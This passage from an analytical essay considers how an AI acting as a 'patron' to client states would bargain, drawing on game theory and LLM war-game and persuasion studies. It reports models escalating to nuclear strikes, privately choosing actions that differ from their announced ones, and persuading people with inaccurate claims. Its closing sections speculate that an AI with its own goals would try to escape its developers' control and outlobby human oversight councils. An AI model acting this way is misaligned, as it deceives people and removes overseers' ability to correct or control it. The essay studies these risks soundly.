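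| Sunk costs | Past support leads others to expect more, so stopping may alarm them | Leaders hate to admit that they wasted lives and money |
| Threats it will not carry out | Carrying out the threat would cost more than giving way | Leaders can seldom bind themselves or their successors |
| Domestic opinion | Anyone whose consent the patron needs can ask for something in return | Elections, legislatures, donors and newspapers |

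An AI patron would face everything in the middle column. It might also have some of the human traits, because today's language models learn from human writing.

### Attention

South Korea won two disputes with the United States in the 2000s partly because Americans hardly noticed them. An AI patron could avoid this kind of neglect by running more copies of itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration in which nine agents built on Anthropic's Claude model worked in parallel on a safety research problem and shared their findings in a common forum. They worked a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. At that price, a patron could keep an agent watching each of forty clients around the clock for a year for about $8 million. OpenAI's researchers already often run several coding agents at once.

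The nine agents closed 97 per cent of the performance gap in their task, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. But a research problem with a measurable score is easier to divide up than a quarrel with a foreign government. The patron would still have to choose between clients, since forty well-informed agents might each recommend spending the same money on a different client. And closer attention does not always hurt a client, as Portugal found in 1962.

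### Reputation in simulated crises

The chain-store game showed why even a purely calculating patron might defend a worthless client. It is harder to find out whether an AI system would also dislike looking weak. The nearest evidence comes from war games between language models. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) reported that several early models tended to escalate simplified conflicts in ways that were hard to predict.

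In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. Every turn, both players moved at the same time. Each assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

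No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of 268 nuclear threats and strikes. The models often cited reputation to explain their choices. In a game between two copies of Claude, one wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve", and began a large nuclear campaign.

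A client might try to exploit such a patron by warning it that others were watching. But a patron this worried about yielding would also resist its clients' demands, because giving in to one would encourage the rest.

The rules of the game explain part of the result. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory, and territory decided the winner, so a concession could only lose territory. Much of the concern for reputation also came from the instructions, which described one leader as image-conscious and listed credibility among his main concerns. Some scenarios warned that allies might defect if he backed down. Payne answers that the models behaved very differently under the same instructions. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played a scenario about an alliance, neither went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, though one was slowly losing territory. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost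 every open-ended game but won six of the eight games with a deadline, in which it was far more willing to use nuclear weapons. If a deadline can change a model's behaviour this much, a client could not count on its concern for reputation.

Payne's games include no client state. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) comes closer by simulating American pressure on Denmark over Greenland, a self-governing Danish territory. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada for five rounds. In each round they chose from eight actions, including an offer, economic pressure, an appeal to an institution and a concession. In the English-language games, players chose an escalatory action 10.7 per cent of the time under neutral instructions. The rate rose to 28.6 per cent when the instructions presented an American takeover as a real possibility,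 though Claude Opus 4.7's rate barely changed. When the instructions stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future, the overall rate was 10.9 per cent.

Adl and Williams take this as evidence that legal arguments restrain the models. But the legal wording did no better than the neutral wording, and only games combining it with the takeover wording could show that it offset the pressure. The rates also cover all six players, so they don't show how the patron alone behaved. A more basic problem is that, by the paper's own classification, 1,160 of the 3,615 games came from a stand-in program instead of a real model. These include most of the Danish and Mandarin games and about one in eight of the English ones.

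Today's models are weak evidence of how a future AI patron would behave, even when the data are sound. In these games they play human leaders for a few turns, with nothing of their own at stake, and their training data include a great deal of Cold War strategy. They also go out of date quickly. Adl and Williams were testing later versions of GPT and Claude three months after Payne published. A system that had pursued its own goals for long enough to acquire clients might behave quite differently.

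### Money already spent

Suppose a patron has spent 90 on a client that is worth 20 to it, and saving the client would take another 30. A patron that ignores what it has already spent will stop, because 30 is more than 20. A president may carry on to avoid admitting that he wasted the 90. But if abandoning the client would also make other clients doubt the patron, and that doubt would do 15 worth of damage, even a patron that ignores past spending should spend the 30, because stopping would lose it 35. The earlier spending matters to such a patron only because it led others to expect more. Kennedy's officials recognised this effect when they acknowledged that their aid to Diem would itself put American prestige at stake, and an AI patron would face it too.

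Language models may share some of the president's reluctance. In a 2025 paper, Payne reported that prospect theory, which describes how people gamble more to avoid a loss than to make a gain, emerges in these models. GPT-5.2's late nuclear strikes fit this pattern. But the strikes may also have been good strategy, because a player facing certain defeat on the last turn has little to lose by gambling.

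### Threats that carry themselves out

In the earlier example of a government close to collapse, the patron would lose 30 by sending aid and 40 by letting the client fall, so its threat to withhold aid was not believable. An AI patron that decided at the last moment would also send the aid. To make the threat believable, it would have to decide beforehand to withhold aid and show the client that it could not change its mind.

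Game theorists have modeled how software might do this. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player could do better by changing only its own program.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which is Salib and Goldstein's game of attack and restraint with every payoff divided by a thousand. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and players who simply choose an action will both defect. But if both submit the same program, which cooperates with an identical program and defects against any other, they both cooperate and get 3. If one player switched to a different program, the other player's program would defect and the one who switched would get at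 most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

An AI patron could use the same idea to control aid. Its program would release aid if the client had reformed and withhold it otherwise, and the client could read the program in advance. If the client's ruler would lose 20 by reforming and 100 if his government fell, he would reform, and the patron would never have to let him fall. Diem could not have used his weakness as leverage over such a patron.

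Under the rule, the patron would let a client fall even if it really could not reform, and would lose 40 when aid would have cost only 30. The patron could add an exception for governments unable to comply, but then every client would have a reason to look incapable and would regain its old leverage.

Binding commitments could sometimes favour the client. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure by itself. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) notes that repeated games can produce the same outcomes. These include bargains in which the client gets most of the gain. A client that could commit first, perhaps with the kind of automatic system that Salib and Goldstein mention, would leave the patron to choose between meeting its demands and losing the alliance. But a human government cannot publish its decision-making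 as code, so the AI could usually commit more easily.

The AI also faces practical obstacles. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's original constructions very brittle. A program that requires an exact copy will punish another program that behaves identically but has one line written differently. Programs that run the other's code to see what it would do avoid this problem, but Cooper and colleagues prove that they cannot reach all of Tennenholtz's outcomes without a shared source of random numbers. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models to interpret code approximately. A human client would still struggle to check its AI patron, because a large neural network is not a list of readable rules.

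The client may not need to be certain, though. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) also considers partial transparency, in which a program has only a belief about the other's code. In the earlier example of conditional aid, a 40 per cent chance of refusal was enough to make the ruler reform, so an inspection that left him half convinced that the patron would refuse would also be enough.

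### Who would persuade whom?

People can talk today's AI systems into concessions. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office, and employees persuaded it to give them discounts and free goods. Developers train such models to be helpful, which may make them softer bargainers than a finance minister. Payne suspects that training on human approval also explains GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games. But the shop's concessions were small, and a system that gave its resources to anyone who asked would be unlikely to become a patron.

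The evidence that AI can persuade people is stronger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. AI shifted their views on British policy questions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Letting the debaters practise against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it.

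The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed. The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume, since it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. In another of the experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising money for Save the Children.

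A client's envoys would therefore probably be less persuasive than the patron they were lobbying. The patron could also appeal directly to the client's citizens, much as Taiwan's friends appealed to American voters. But when Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the policy questions again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. A patron that wanted lasting support would have to keep talking to people. The researchers caution that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than the persuaders they tested.

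Nobody in these experiments tried to persuade the AI. Even a system that argues well may have to rely on a client for information that only the client can observe, such as how loyal the client's army is.

### Could an AI patron have factions?

Clients gained influence in Washington because presidents need other people's votes, money and cooperation. An AI patron would be divided in the same way if its decisions needed the consent of someone with different goals. No experiment has tested how clients might use such divisions, so the best guide is how governments behave.

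Copies of one AI system are unlikely to form factions that a client could exploit if they all pursue the same goal, but they can have different goals. The two copies of Claude in Payne's tournament were told to lead rival states, so they fought a simulated nuclear war, which was over in seven turns. An AI patron might assign one copy to protect a client and another to cut costs, and judge each by its own results. The first copy would then have a reason to argue for supporting the client, as an air force does for a country where it has a runway. But the patron could rewrite the copy's instructions overnight, whereas a president cannot easily replace his air force.

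Developers would matter more as long as they could retrain the system or shut it down. A client could lobby the company, its investors or the government that regulated it, and the AI would have to take the result into account. In their work on persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues similarly observe that the companies that build the most capable systems could decide which positions their models argue for. Clients would lose this influence if the system escaped its developers' control, and a system with goals of its own would have a reason to try to escape.

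Human staff, such as the technicians who run the data centres, could also speak up for a client or refuse to work against it. Unless some rule protected their influence, it would last only while the AI needed their work. An American senator, for example, keeps his vote even if the president doesn't need his advice. People might get similar protection by requiring a human council to approve any decision to cut off a client. The client's friends could then lobby the council, but the AI could too, and might well do it better.
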